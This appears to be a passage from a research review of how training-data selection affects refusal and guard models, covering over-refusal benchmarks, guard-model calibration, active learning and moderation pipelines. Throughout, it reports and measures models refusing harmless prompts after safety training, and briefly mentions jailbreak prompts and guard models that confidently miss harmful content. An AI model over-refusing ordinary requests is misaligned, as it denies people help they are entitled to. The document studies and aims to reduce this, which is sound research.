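Pan and colleagues developed RASS (Representation-Aware Safety Sampling), a method for finding harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse. An open model, Mixtral 8×7B, writes toxic prompts in 12 categories and seven languages, then rewrites each as five harmless prompts that still sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o help filter out rewrites that are still toxic.

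The next step is to find the region between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text internally. For each language, Pan and colleagues take 120 of the harmless prompts that enough of a panel of chat models refuse, along with a set of toxic prompts. They record the target model's hidden state h for each prompt and use principal component analysis, written g, to compress it to a few dimensions. The direction from toxic prompts to over-refused ones is

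v = average g(h) of over-refused prompts − average g(h) of toxic prompts

which they scale to length 1. A candidate prompt x then gets the score

score(x) = [g(h(x)) − g(h(toxic))] · v / ‖g(h(x)) − g(h(toxic))‖

RASS scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between v and the line from the toxic reference point to the candidate, then keeps the candidates with the highest scores. This takes only one pass through the model per prompt, whereas checking for a refusal directly requires generating a whole response and having another model judge it.

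Unlike uncertainty selection, RASS considers only harmless prompts, and its score depends on direction, so it does not measure how far a prompt is from the boundary. It also favours prompts that resemble those several models refuse. The target model may refuse some of these every time, and an uncertainty score would rank those last.

RASS is good at finding over-refusals in some models. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the English prompts in the filtered pool but 61% of those in MORBench, the benchmark Pan and colleagues built with RASS. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the refusal rate was only slightly higher on MORBench, at 2.1% compared with 1.6% in the pool.

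To see whether these prompts also make good training data, they used DPO on 2,400 of them, with GPT-4o's response as the preferred one and the target model's own response as the rejected one. For comparison, they trained on random prompts from the filtered pool. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused, on MORBench and on a difficult subset of OR-Bench, an older over-refusal benchmark:

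| Extra training | Llama 2, MORBench | Llama 2, OR-Bench | Qwen2.5, MORBench | Qwen2.5, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 76.5% | 25.4% | 52.3% |
| Random prompts | 32.3% | 75.1% | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| RASS prompts | 31.8% | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.5% |

The selected prompts reduced over-refusal about twice as much as random ones, and they did better in all four comparisons. But the advantage was at most 1.3 percentage points, which is about one standard error for a refusal rate measured on 1,000 prompts. MORBench is also a favourable test for the selected prompts, because its own prompts come from the top of the same kind of ranking. The practical effect was small with either set, since Llama 2 still refused almost three-quarters of the OR-Bench prompts.

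Pan and colleagues conclude that RASS preserves safety, but they tested the trained models only on harmless prompts. The training prompts were also all harmless, and the models were trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses to them, so a model that had become more willing to answer everything would have produced the same results.

Together with the jailbreak experiment, this suggests that training on prompts near the refusal boundary moves it toward more refusal when the prompts are labeled harmful and toward less when they are labeled harmless. Difficult harmful prompts led to more over-refusal than random harmful ones, and harmless prompts close to refusal led to slightly less over-refusal than random harmless ones.

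### Failed and unstable examples in a guard model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, trained a guard model on difficult examples from both sides. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 812,000 labelled prompts and responses, then had it classify training examples three times each. The number of correct verdicts determined what happened next:

| Correct verdicts | Group | Further training |
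|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Mastered | None |
| 0 of 3 | Failed | Extra copies, with written reasoning that leads to the right label |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | Unstable | DPO, preferring the model's correct outputs to its incorrect ones |

The unstable group is close to what uncertainty selection would pick. The failed group is mostly confident mistakes, which Liu and colleagues could separate from the mastered examples only because they already had every label. Sorting examples by three attempts is also imprecise, since an example that the model gets right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of counting as mastered.

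They report F1 scores after each stage. The XSTest column below is for classifying prompts, and Sorry-Bench is a collection of unsafe requests:

| Stage | XSTest | Sorry-Bench | Average of ten prompt benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before difficult examples | 0.936 | 0.702 | 0.859 |
| After extra copies of failed examples | 0.867 | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| After DPO on unstable examples | 0.929 | 0.846 | 0.886 |

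The extra copies helped on Sorry-Bench and hurt on XSTest, and DPO then recovered most of the loss on XSTest while improving Sorry-Bench further. It is tempting to conclude that the failed examples made the guard model too strict and the unstable ones made its boundary more accurate. But F1 combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe prompts that the model flags, FP the number of safe prompts it flags, and FN the number of unsafe prompts it misses. The drop in score from 0.936 to 0.867 could reflect more over-refusal or more harmful compliance. If the model flagged all 200 of XSTest's unsafe prompts at both stages, the number of safe prompts it flagged would have risen from 27 to 61. If it flagged no safe prompts at either stage, the number of unsafe prompts it missed would have risen from 24 to 47.

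The drop on XSTest was probably due to flagging safe prompts, though the evidence from Sorry-Bench is indirect. If every prompt in Sorry-Bench was unsafe, the F1 scores imply that the share flagged rose from 54% to 69% and then to 73%. A model that flags many more unsafe prompts on one benchmark has probably not started missing them on another. Publishing the two error rates for XSTest would show whether this explanation is right.

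The experiment also lacks a control that copied random examples instead of failed ones, so the effect of the choice of examples can't be separated from the effect of further training with written reasoning. Changes in training format alone had large effects. The simplest version, with no reasoning in its training data, scored 0.871 on XSTest and 0.816 on Sorry-Bench, almost the same as the version after the extra copies.

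*DT-Guard* also doesn't compare DPO on unstable examples with DPO on randomly chosen ones. That control would be difficult to build because the method needs both a correct and an incorrect output from the model for each example, and the model produces no incorrect outputs for examples it has mastered. Ordinary fine-tuning on the unstable examples would at least show whether the gain came from the examples or from the preference training. The results are encouraging evidence that training on uncertain examples can improve decisions on both sides of a boundary, but the evidence is limited to a guard model trained with DPO.

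### Refusals on one side only

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a policy under which Qwen3-8B should refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but answer factual questions about the same political topics.

The model wrote its own training refusals. Each harmful prompt was given to the model with an added instruction to refuse, and a guard model called WildGuard checked whether the sampled response was a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool) failed this check. A pipeline that keeps only verified refusals silently drops these prompts.

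The dropped prompts are probably among the ones that matter most. The model complied with them even when told to refuse, so it is likely to comply without that instruction too. Dropping them causes a different selection bias from uncertainty selection, because it depends on whether the model produced the desired response. This bias can also affect a dataset whose developer never meant to select anything. López-Ávila and colleagues dealt with it by retrying up to four times with stronger instructions, which left only 79 failures, or 0.20%.

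They then trained on the completed set, which contained only refusals. After four epochs (passes through the data), the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Very few of those prompts concern politics, so the refusals had spread far beyond that topic.

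It isn't clear how much the recovered prompts contributed to this. The best evidence comes from versions that also included about 5,000 general harmless prompts. With answers from an outside dataset, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% when the team left out the failed prompts and 25.2% when it put them back with generic refusals. With Qwen's own answers to almost the same harmless prompts, the figures were 5.2% and 4.4%. This suggests that difficult refusals cause over-refusal when the harmless training data is poor, but cause little or none when it is good. However, the XSTest rate differed by up to 8 percentage points between two random seeds in other comparisons, so a 10-point gap between single runs is not strong evidence.

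### Boundary pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues also built boundary pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless prompt about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning the force as malicious. Because both prompts share a topic, a model has to distinguish them by what the user is asking for.

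They added 4,986 of the harmless halves to the training data and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs:

| | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) |

The second model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. If it is nine times as bad, the second model is worse on this test, but it would be better in a deployment where harmless political questions greatly outnumber harmful requests, as they usually would.

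This is the clearest evidence that labelling harmless prompts near the boundary reduces over-refusal there. The effect is far larger than the differences between seeds, and it also appeared in a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. Training that model on a checked version of the harmless halves cut over-refusal on the test pairs from 82.0% to 28.7%, while refusal of the harmful prompts fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. The training method may have helped. For harmless prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities it had before safety training, rather than training it to imitate a particular answer.

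The improvement did not extend to XSTest, where adding the checked harmless halves left Qwen's over-refusal at 13.2% and slightly increased the DeepSeek model's. Reducing over-refusal on XSTest took other data, including a set of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording. Ten of the 18 kinds of prompt in that set are the ten that make up XSTest's safe prompts, so that data also added labels in the region being tested.

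### When labels on both sides are not enough

Lu and colleagues tried the simplest remedy for one-sided data. To their 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals they added XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and then measured over-refusal on XSTest itself and on other benchmarks. They compared this with contrastive refinement, a method of their own that uses the same 250 prompts in an earlier stage of training. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model answered:

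| Model and test | Refusals only | Safe prompts added | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, XSTest | 73% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OR-Bench | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 66% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest | 79% | 84% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench | 59% | 59% | 85% |

Adding the safe prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal in some cases but not in others. The models still refused between 16% and 26% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on them, so missing labels probably don't explain these refusals.

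The number of examples probably matters. There were four refusals for every added safe prompt, while López-Ávila and colleagues had an even less favourable ratio but used about 20 times as many harmless examples. Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on K, the similarity that makes refusals spread from one prompt to another. K was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic, and it hardly changed during fine-tuning. Training on a refusal therefore continues to make the model more likely to refuse these harmless prompts, and training on an answer to one of them makes it less likely to refuse toxic prompts.

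Contrastive refinement is meant to lower K before the model learns to refuse. It uses the 250 toxic-sounding prompts and 500 toxic ones, without responses. At a middle layer, it pulls the representations of prompts in the same group together and pushes those in different groups apart, pushing hardest on the pairs that the model distinguishes least well. The later layers stay fixed during this step, and ordinary safety fine-tuning follows.

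The justification is an inequality. If h and h′ are the middle-layer representations of two prompts, then under some smoothness assumptions

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + Δ

where c is a constant, Q is a matrix that weights the different directions and Δ is a small remainder. Making h and h′ less similar lowers the right-hand side. That alone does not guarantee a lower K, because a quantity can stay where it is while its upper limit falls. But Lu and colleagues also estimated K for samples of 25 prompts of each kind, and the similarity between toxic and toxic-sounding prompts did drop substantially.

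The gain on XSTest is partly due to training on its prompts. OR-Bench is a better test, and the share of its harmless prompts that the models answered was 11 to 37 percentage points higher than after refusal training alone. The share of safe responses to toxic prompts rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest model and fell by one or two percentage points in the others. For the two larger models, a judge preferred answers from the version trained without contrastive refinement slightly more often, so the method has some downside.

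Both-sided labels therefore contained enough information to reduce over-refusal considerably. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 of them did not make good use of it.

### Does it depend on labelling both sides?

A simple hypothesis that would explain much of this is that training near the boundary raises over-refusal when nearly all the labels there are refusals, and lowers it when the training set also includes harmless prompts from the same region. The largest changes are consistent with this. Refusal-only training raised over-refusal from 2% to 74% on XSTest in López-Ávila and colleagues' model, and to above 78% on jailbreak-style prompts in both of Gupta and colleagues' models. Adding harmless prompts of the relevant kind reduced over-refusal in both studies. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a reasoning model learned to over-refuse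 from only ten examples, all of them harmful prompts.

A developer who measures harmfulness but not over-refusal may still find refusal-only training sets attractive. In ten random trials with 50 safety examples each, Pham and colleagues consistently got their least harmful models from such sets.

Other results show that the hypothesis is too simple. Lu and colleagues labelled both sides and gained little. In the jailbreak experiment, the hard half caused more over-refusal than the random half even when harmless look-alikes made up 50% of the training data. The harmless halves of boundary pairs did not improve XSTest results. A better version of the hypothesis would require harmless labels in the same region as the refusals, and enough of them to counteract the spread of refusals.

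The wording of the responses may also explain some of the over-refusal. Kim and Kim greatly reduced over-refusal by removing stock refusals from the responses, without adding any harmless look-alikes. They have since repeated the comparison with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples, and training only on explanations gave the lowest over-refusal at every size. So one-sided prompts cause less over-refusal when the responses explain the refusal. But wording can't explain the results for boundary pairs, because the refusals there stayed the same while the harmless examples changed.

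If the revised hypothesis is right, the effect of uncertainty selection on over-refusal depends heavily on the pool. In a pool of real user requests, many of the prompts that a reasonably calibrated model is unsure about will be harmless, so the loop will collect labels on both sides of the refusal boundary, and over-refusal near it should fall. In a pool that combines harmful prompts with ordinary instructions, few of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, so nearly all the uncertain prompts will be harmful. Selecting them will produce much the same training set as Gupta and colleagues' hard half, and over-refusal should rise.

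### An experiment that would decide it

The hypothesis could be tested by choosing the harmful and the harmless training prompts separately, each either by uncertainty or at random:

| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Over-refusal near the boundary, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Random | Highest |
| Random | Random | Intermediate |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Lower than with random prompts on both sides |
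| Random | Uncertain | Lowest, but with more harmful compliance |

All four training sets should have the same size, the same share of harmful prompts and the same style of response. Annotators should label the prompts without knowing which set they belong to. The harmless prompts have to include many that look harmful, or there will be few uncertain ones to choose from. Gupta and colleagues' two mixed versions roughly correspond to the first two rows. The third row is the closest to what a selection loop would do with a good pool, but nobody appears to have trained a chat model on it.

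The most informative comparison is between training on random harmful and harmless prompts and training on uncertain prompts of both kinds. If the uncertain prompts reduce over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance, then the extra over-refusal in the jailbreak experiment came from selecting only one of the two classes by difficulty. If they increase over-refusal even with balanced labels, the borderline prompts themselves are the problem, perhaps because their labels are contested or because the model can't learn the distinctions. Repeating the comparison with labels that several annotators agree on would help separate those two causes.

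Letting the loop choose a fifth training set freely from a realistic pool would show what happens when nobody controls the balance. Comparing that set with the third row would measure the effect of the pool's composition.

The tests would need more prompts than usual. With 250 safe prompts, as in XSTest, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 10% to about 19%, but would probably miss a much smaller one. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%, it would need about 1,800 harmless prompts for each model. It would also need several training runs per training set, because XSTest results can differ a lot between seeds. Error rates should be reported separately for boundary pairs and for a random sample of real requests, because a model could improve on the pairs while getting worse on the requests that most users send.

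## Whether confident errors go unseen and broader sampling finds them

Uncertainty selection picks a model's confident mistakes last. The damage depends on how often models make such mistakes and how many labels it takes to find them by sampling at random or across clusters of similar prompts.

### How confident guard models are when they are wrong

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on public benchmarks. They sorted each model's predictions into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

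ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Group m holds nₘ of the N predictions. A model has an ECE of zero if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example. An ECE above 10% usually counts as poor, and the lowest average was 14.4% for classifying prompts and 11.4% for classifying responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

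Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.1% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy at every confidence level, it recognised at most 32% of them as harmful. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 8.8% on the same requests but 33.4% on another benchmark, Aegis. Newer guard models are still miscalibrated. The best-calibrated model in *Safety Reconstructed* had an average ECE of 8.75%, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher.

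A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1 score, it was wrong about at most 13.4% of the prompts, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 35 points. Uncertainty selection would probably pick out many of these jailbreaks.

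Overconfidence doesn't necessarily hide errors either, because a selection loop only ranks prompts. If a model is 95% confident when wrong and 99.9% confident when right, the loop still selects the errors first. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy that Liu, Huang and colleagues found useful for response classification, wouldn't change which prompts the loop selects. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant, which pulls every probability towards 0.5 without changing the order of |p − 0.5|. Contextual calibration, which worked better for prompts, shifts the scores and can change the order.

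When nearly every confidence score is at the maximum, selecting data by uncertainty would be close to arbitrary. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes such scores in a language model that runs on users' devices. The model refused harmless requests and made up answers to questions with false premises, but its confidence signal was saturated and so did not flag these errors. Its confident wrong answers also looked the same as its confident right ones across fifteen features visible to users.

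### Little class bias in deep text classifiers

The best evidence against large gaps comes from *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (Prabhu, Dognin and Singh, 2019). The researchers ran 2,304 active learning experiments on eight datasets of news, reviews and other texts, each with 120,000 to 3.6 million examples. They compared a small neural classifier, FastText.zip, with naive Bayes, and mostly selected examples by entropy.

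They looked for missing classes by measuring the label entropy of each selected set. Entropy is highest when all classes have equal shares. FastText's sets came within 5% of the maximum on every dataset. Naive Bayes often selected unbalanced batches, but its final sets were balanced too.

The starting set also mattered much less than in Mussmann and Liang's simulation. FastText runs that started from different random examples selected 43–80% of the same texts, compared with 44–81% for runs that started from the same examples and less than 4% by chance. For naive Bayes, the overlap between different starts ranged from 14% to 90%. This is evidence against the prediction that uncertainty selection gives very different results from different starting sets, at least for a neural classifier with many labels.

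Prabhu and colleagues agree that the selected texts were a biased sample, but they consider the bias desirable. On four datasets, they trained a support vector machine on all the data and identified its support vectors, the examples that determine its boundary. The selection loop had picked 45–86% of them, compared with 9–21% by chance. A larger language model, ULMFiT, reached the same 99.2% accuracy on DBPedia with 10% of the data as with all of it. On AG News, it reached 93.7% with 20% of the data and 95.0% with all of it.

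These are good results for uncertainty selection, but class balance cannot reveal a gap inside a class. In refusal data, the "harmful" class contains many kinds of request. Suppose a balanced set of 10,000 prompts should include 100 from one harmful cluster, but the loop misses them all. The harmful share falls only from 50% to 49.5%, and the label entropy falls by 0.00005. Accuracy is not a much better check, because a classifier with 99.2% accuracy could be wrong about every prompt in a cluster that makes up 0.5% of the data.

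The datasets were also easier than refusal data. Their classes were equally common, and the loop labelled 10–20% of each dataset, or roughly 23,000 to 585,000 texts. Prabhu and colleagues excluded the case in which new kinds of text appear over time. The missed clusters in Schütze and colleagues' study were inside a single class of relevant articles, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

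### Searching among confident predictions

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, looked only among a model's confident predictions for errors, which they call unknown unknowns. In one test, they trained classifiers on photographs of black dogs and cats that were not black. A classifier could learn to tell the animals apart by colour alone and then confidently label a white dog as a cat.

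Their method begins with a class for which mistakes are costly. For a refusal model, this would be "safe to answer". It collects every example that the model put in this class with at least 65% confidence, and divides these examples into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then labels one random example at a time, each time from the group with the highest value of

ū(i) + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

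Here ū(i) is the average reward from group i so far, n is the total number of labels, and nᵢ is the number from group i. Finding an error earns a reward of 1, minus a small penalty for labelling. The square-root term is large for groups with few labels, so the method keeps exploring them while returning to groups where it has already found errors. The full version also accounts for groups running out of examples.

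On the photographs, this search found errors more efficiently than labelling images at random, labelling the least confident of the confident predictions, or labelling the images that looked least like the training data. It often returned to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs but seldom to white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors are concentrated in certain groups and that the features distinguish those groups from the rest. Without useful features, no method can beat a blind search. Their experiments also allowed a large number of labels, equal to 20% of all the confident predictions, which would be 200,000 labels for a pool of a million confidently answered prompts. In most of their tests, they removed whole subgroups from the training data, so the resulting errors were probably more common and more tightly grouped than rare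 harms would be.

### Selecting within clusters

A selection loop can also spread its labels across clusters while it is still training the model. Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, proposed such a method because a classifier can become "confidently wrong" about examples and then never ask about them. The method works as follows:

1. Convert each text into a vector with a separate language model, and group the pool into ten clusters. Because the vectors don't come from the classifier, its blind spots don't shape the clusters.
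2. Divide a labelled development set among the same clusters and measure the classifier's accuracy Aᵢ in each.
3. Share out the next N labels in proportion to the error rates, so that cluster i gets lᵢ = N(1 − Aᵢ) / Σⱼ(1 − Aⱼ).
4. Split cluster i into lᵢ smaller clusters and label the most uncertain text in each.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat from the second step.

Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate in nine clusters and 10% accurate in the tenth. Out of 50 labels, the tenth cluster gets 25 and the others get about three each. The tenth gets this share even if the classifier is fully confident about every text in it, in which case ordinary uncertainty selection would give it no labels.

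Hassan and Alikhani tested the method on eight datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech, emotions and types of question. Each classifier began with 50 random labels and received more in batches of 50. At five budgets, from 100 to 300 labels, they compared macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally. This gave 40 comparisons with each baseline:

| D-CALM compared with | Ahead, BERT | Ahead by over 5 points, BERT | Ahead, support vector machine | Ahead by over 5 points, support vector machine |
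|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 33 | 15 | 26 | 10 |
| Uncertainty selection | 32 | 12 | 30 | 11 |
| Uncertainty selection within ten fixed clusters | 28 | 11 | 34 | 16 |

The 40 comparisons provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because the five budgets on each dataset are successive points in the same training runs. The support vector machine results suggest that clustering alone does not reliably help, since D-CALM beat the fixed clusters more often than it beat random selection.

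The most relevant result comes from a dataset of hate speech labelled by target. After one round, uncertainty selection had chosen more than 25 texts about Jews but fewer than five about people of colour. D-CALM, which uses clustering, chose twice as many texts about people of colour as uncertainty selection, and twice as many about disabled people as random selection. Errors on texts about both groups fell. This is direct evidence that uncertainty selection can under-select some kinds of harmful text and that clustering can reduce the problem. However, this classifier had a separate label for each target, and training a refusal model only on the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would give less information about which kinds of harmful text it misses.

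The development set is a serious drawback because it held between 500 and 2,400 labelled texts, while the training set never exceeded 300. A developer who could label 2,400 randomly chosen texts would want to train on many of them, and the comparison doesn't include that option.

D-CALM would also struggle with small gaps. If the classifier mislabels every text in a group that makes up 0.5% of the pool, and the group falls within one of ten equal clusters, the group is 5% of that cluster and raises the cluster's error rate from, say, 10% to 14.5%. The cluster's share of a 50-label batch rises only from five labels to about seven. A development set of 2,000 texts would contain about ten from the group, so a person reading the errors in that set would probably notice the gap before D-CALM's sampling revealed it.

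### Rare safety scenarios

In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) used clustering to build a safety dataset of 5,400 short texts in six categories: self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies and harmless messages. The test set contains 2,700 of these texts.

They began with about 11,000 unlabelled Reddit posts and four ways of selecting from them. Each method chose 100 posts for people to label, over five rounds of 20. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variations on each post, which produced a training set of 600 texts per method. Emergencies were the rarest category, at 3% of the test set. The table shows how many each method collected, and how well classifiers trained on each set performed:

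| Selection method | Emergency texts, with variations | Macro-F1, average of five models | Macro-F1, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Uncertainty | 24 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| Core-set (examples chosen to represent the whole pool) | 0 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| Uncertainty within clusters | 30 | 67.7 | 71.6 |

The clustered method had the best average and the most even error rates across categories. But the emergency counts include the variations, so 30 texts correspond to about five original posts and 12 to about two. If 3% of posts are emergencies, a random sample of 100 would contain five or more 19% of the time, so one run of each method is not enough to establish that clustering finds more emergencies.

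Two other results complicate the case for broader sampling. Plain uncertainty selection found more emergencies than random selection and led to a slightly better average score. Core-set selection, which ignores uncertainty and tries to cover the pool, found none. A method that tries to cover the space of texts can evidently still miss a kind of harm, because a rare harm can take up very little of that space. Hassan and colleagues also drew their posts from 15 forums chosen for relevance, so their rarest category was far more common than many harms are in real traffic.

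### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

The best-documented production system to combine uncertain and random examples is the one that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. They took a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with the current moderation model. Three parallel pipelines then picked examples for labelling:

- random examples, so that part of the training data kept the distribution of real traffic
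- examples with a score above a threshold in some category of undesired content
- examples with a score close to 0.5

The team pooled these and sampled each metadata group in proportion to the square root of its size. A source with 10,000 examples would count ten times as much as one with 100, rather than 100 times. This gives small groups more weight, but only if the metadata identifies them.

The high-score pipeline can find harmless text that the model confidently flags, and the uncertainty pipeline can find text the model is unsure about. Only the random pipeline can find undesired text that the model confidently gives a low score.

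To test the mixture, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training, once with the mixed strategy and once with random selection. In each round, the model scored 500,000 samples of traffic, and the strategy chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the examples from the mixed strategy contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones:

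| Category | Random | Mixed strategy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

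At these rates, about 6,000 labels would include two hateful threats under random selection and 40 under the mixed strategy. The model trained on the mixture also improved more in every category on about 5,500 samples of production traffic. But if those samples were random, they would have included only about two hateful threats and five cases of self-harm, too few to measure performance on either.

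The experiment can't isolate the effect of uncertainty selection because the mixed strategy changed several things at once. If each pipeline had supplied a third of the examples, between 17% and 100% of the uncertain ones could have been undesired and the overall rate would still have been 40%. Searching for high scores might account for most of the gain. Markov and colleagues list comparing different strategies as future work, and they had not tried selecting for diversity because of the computation required.

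The loop missed some problems that other methods found. A few subcategories still had very few undesired examples after several rounds, so the team had GPT-3 write more. They also probed the model by deleting words from flagged texts for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which cut a text from 722 characters to 16 on average. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, but others showed that the model had learned the wrong feature. It flagged the phrase "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. Human testers found that it also gave high hate scores to text containing "#" and to some harmless uses of the word "black".

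These are over-generalisations of the kind that cause over-refusal, but uncertainty selection probably didn't cause them. The examples with "all immigrants" came from a public dataset, and the team attributed the "#" problem to academic collections of short tweets. The errors do show that a selection loop can leave confident false alarms in place even when it picks some examples at random. An early version of the model flagged the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The team countered such errors with 69,000 template-based examples that applied the same insult to a group of people or to an object such as a blanket. Adding these examples raised the average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

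### A newer system for offensive advertisements

More recently, Kumar, Xi and colleagues at Google (*Enhancing User Safety*, 2026) built a filter for advertisements that are offensive only in combination with a search. An advertisement for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but not beside a search for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation.

Kumar and colleagues found that a bigger model did not compensate for noisy and scarce labels, and that deeper networks often became more confident in their wrong predictions. They sent likely labelling errors to experts, including cases where an early model had confidently missed offensive content. They also drew training data from both advertisements users had seen and advertisements existing filters had rejected. Using only advertisements users had seen would have left out the offensive content the filters already caught.

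To find rare examples, the team built a graph linking advertisements with similar images and landing pages. An algorithm spread labels from advertisements that people had marked offensive to their neighbours, and the team sampled borderline cases from the result. They report that this uncovered clusters of offensive content "missed by random sampling". Because the links don't depend on the classifier's confidence, the search can find offensive advertisements that the classifier labels harmless, but not clusters with no connection to a known example.

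The finished system reduced the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80% in a live test, with no increase in false alarms. This large improvement also reflects a much larger teacher model, billions of machine-generated labels and a new architecture, and Kumar and colleagues don't measure the graph search's contribution separately.

### How many random labels find a missed cluster

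If a cluster makes up a share f of the pool, the chance that n random labels include at least one of its members is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/f. One example is easy to dismiss as an oddity or a labelling mistake, so a developer may want at least five before concluding that the model has a gap:

| Share of the pool | Random labels for a 95% chance of at least one | Random labels for a 95% chance of at least five |
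|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 920 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 1,830 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,200 |
| 0.04% (self-harm in OpenAI's sample of prompts) | 7,500 | 22,900 |
| 0.017% (hateful threats in the same sample) | 17,600 | 53,800 |

These figures are for one cluster. With 600 random labels and ten separate clusters of 0.5% each, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60%, and raising it to 95% takes about 1,050 labels.

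A modest random share therefore usually finds common gaps but often misses rare ones. If a developer with a budget of 10,000 labels spends 10% of them on random prompts, those 1,000 labels have a 99% chance of including a prompt from a cluster that makes up 0.5% of the pool, but only a 33% chance if the cluster makes up 0.04%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of errors in automated text annotation, uses a similar mixture. It samples 10% of texts uniformly and the rest in proportion to a separate model's prediction of how likely the language model's label is to be wrong. Only the uniform part can select texts with no predicted chance of error, so reaching a cluster of such texts at 0.5% of the pool takes about 6,000 labels in total.

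Sampling only from the prompts that the model is confident about saves few labels, since that is most of them. Clustering can save more, depending on the size of the clusters. Suppose a developer divides the pool into equal clusters and labels the same number of prompts from each. With 200 clusters, a group that makes up 0.5% of the pool could fill one cluster exactly, and one label per cluster would find it, for a total of 200 labels instead of 600. With ten clusters, the group is only 5% of its cluster, and finding it again takes nearly 600 labels. Clustering saves more if a rare but distinctive group forms its own small cluster. Clustering saves nothing if the group is spread evenly across clusters, as harmful requests in innocent wording might be.

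A random sample can put an upper limit on the rate of harmful compliance, which uncertainty selection and clustering cannot do by themselves. If people label 3,000 randomly chosen prompts that the model answered and find none that it should have refused, the rate of harmful compliance among answered prompts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This limit holds however overconfident the model is, as long as the labels are correct and the developer has not trained on those prompts. Checking for harmless prompts that the model refuses requires a separate sample.

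The guarantee covers the overall rate, not the rate for each kind of harm. A model could answer every request in a cluster that makes up 0.04% of traffic and still pass this test, which would be unacceptable for a severe harm. The result also applies only to the traffic the developer sampled. People who discover that a model answers a certain kind of harmful request will send more of them, so a cluster that was too rare to find during training can be common a month later.

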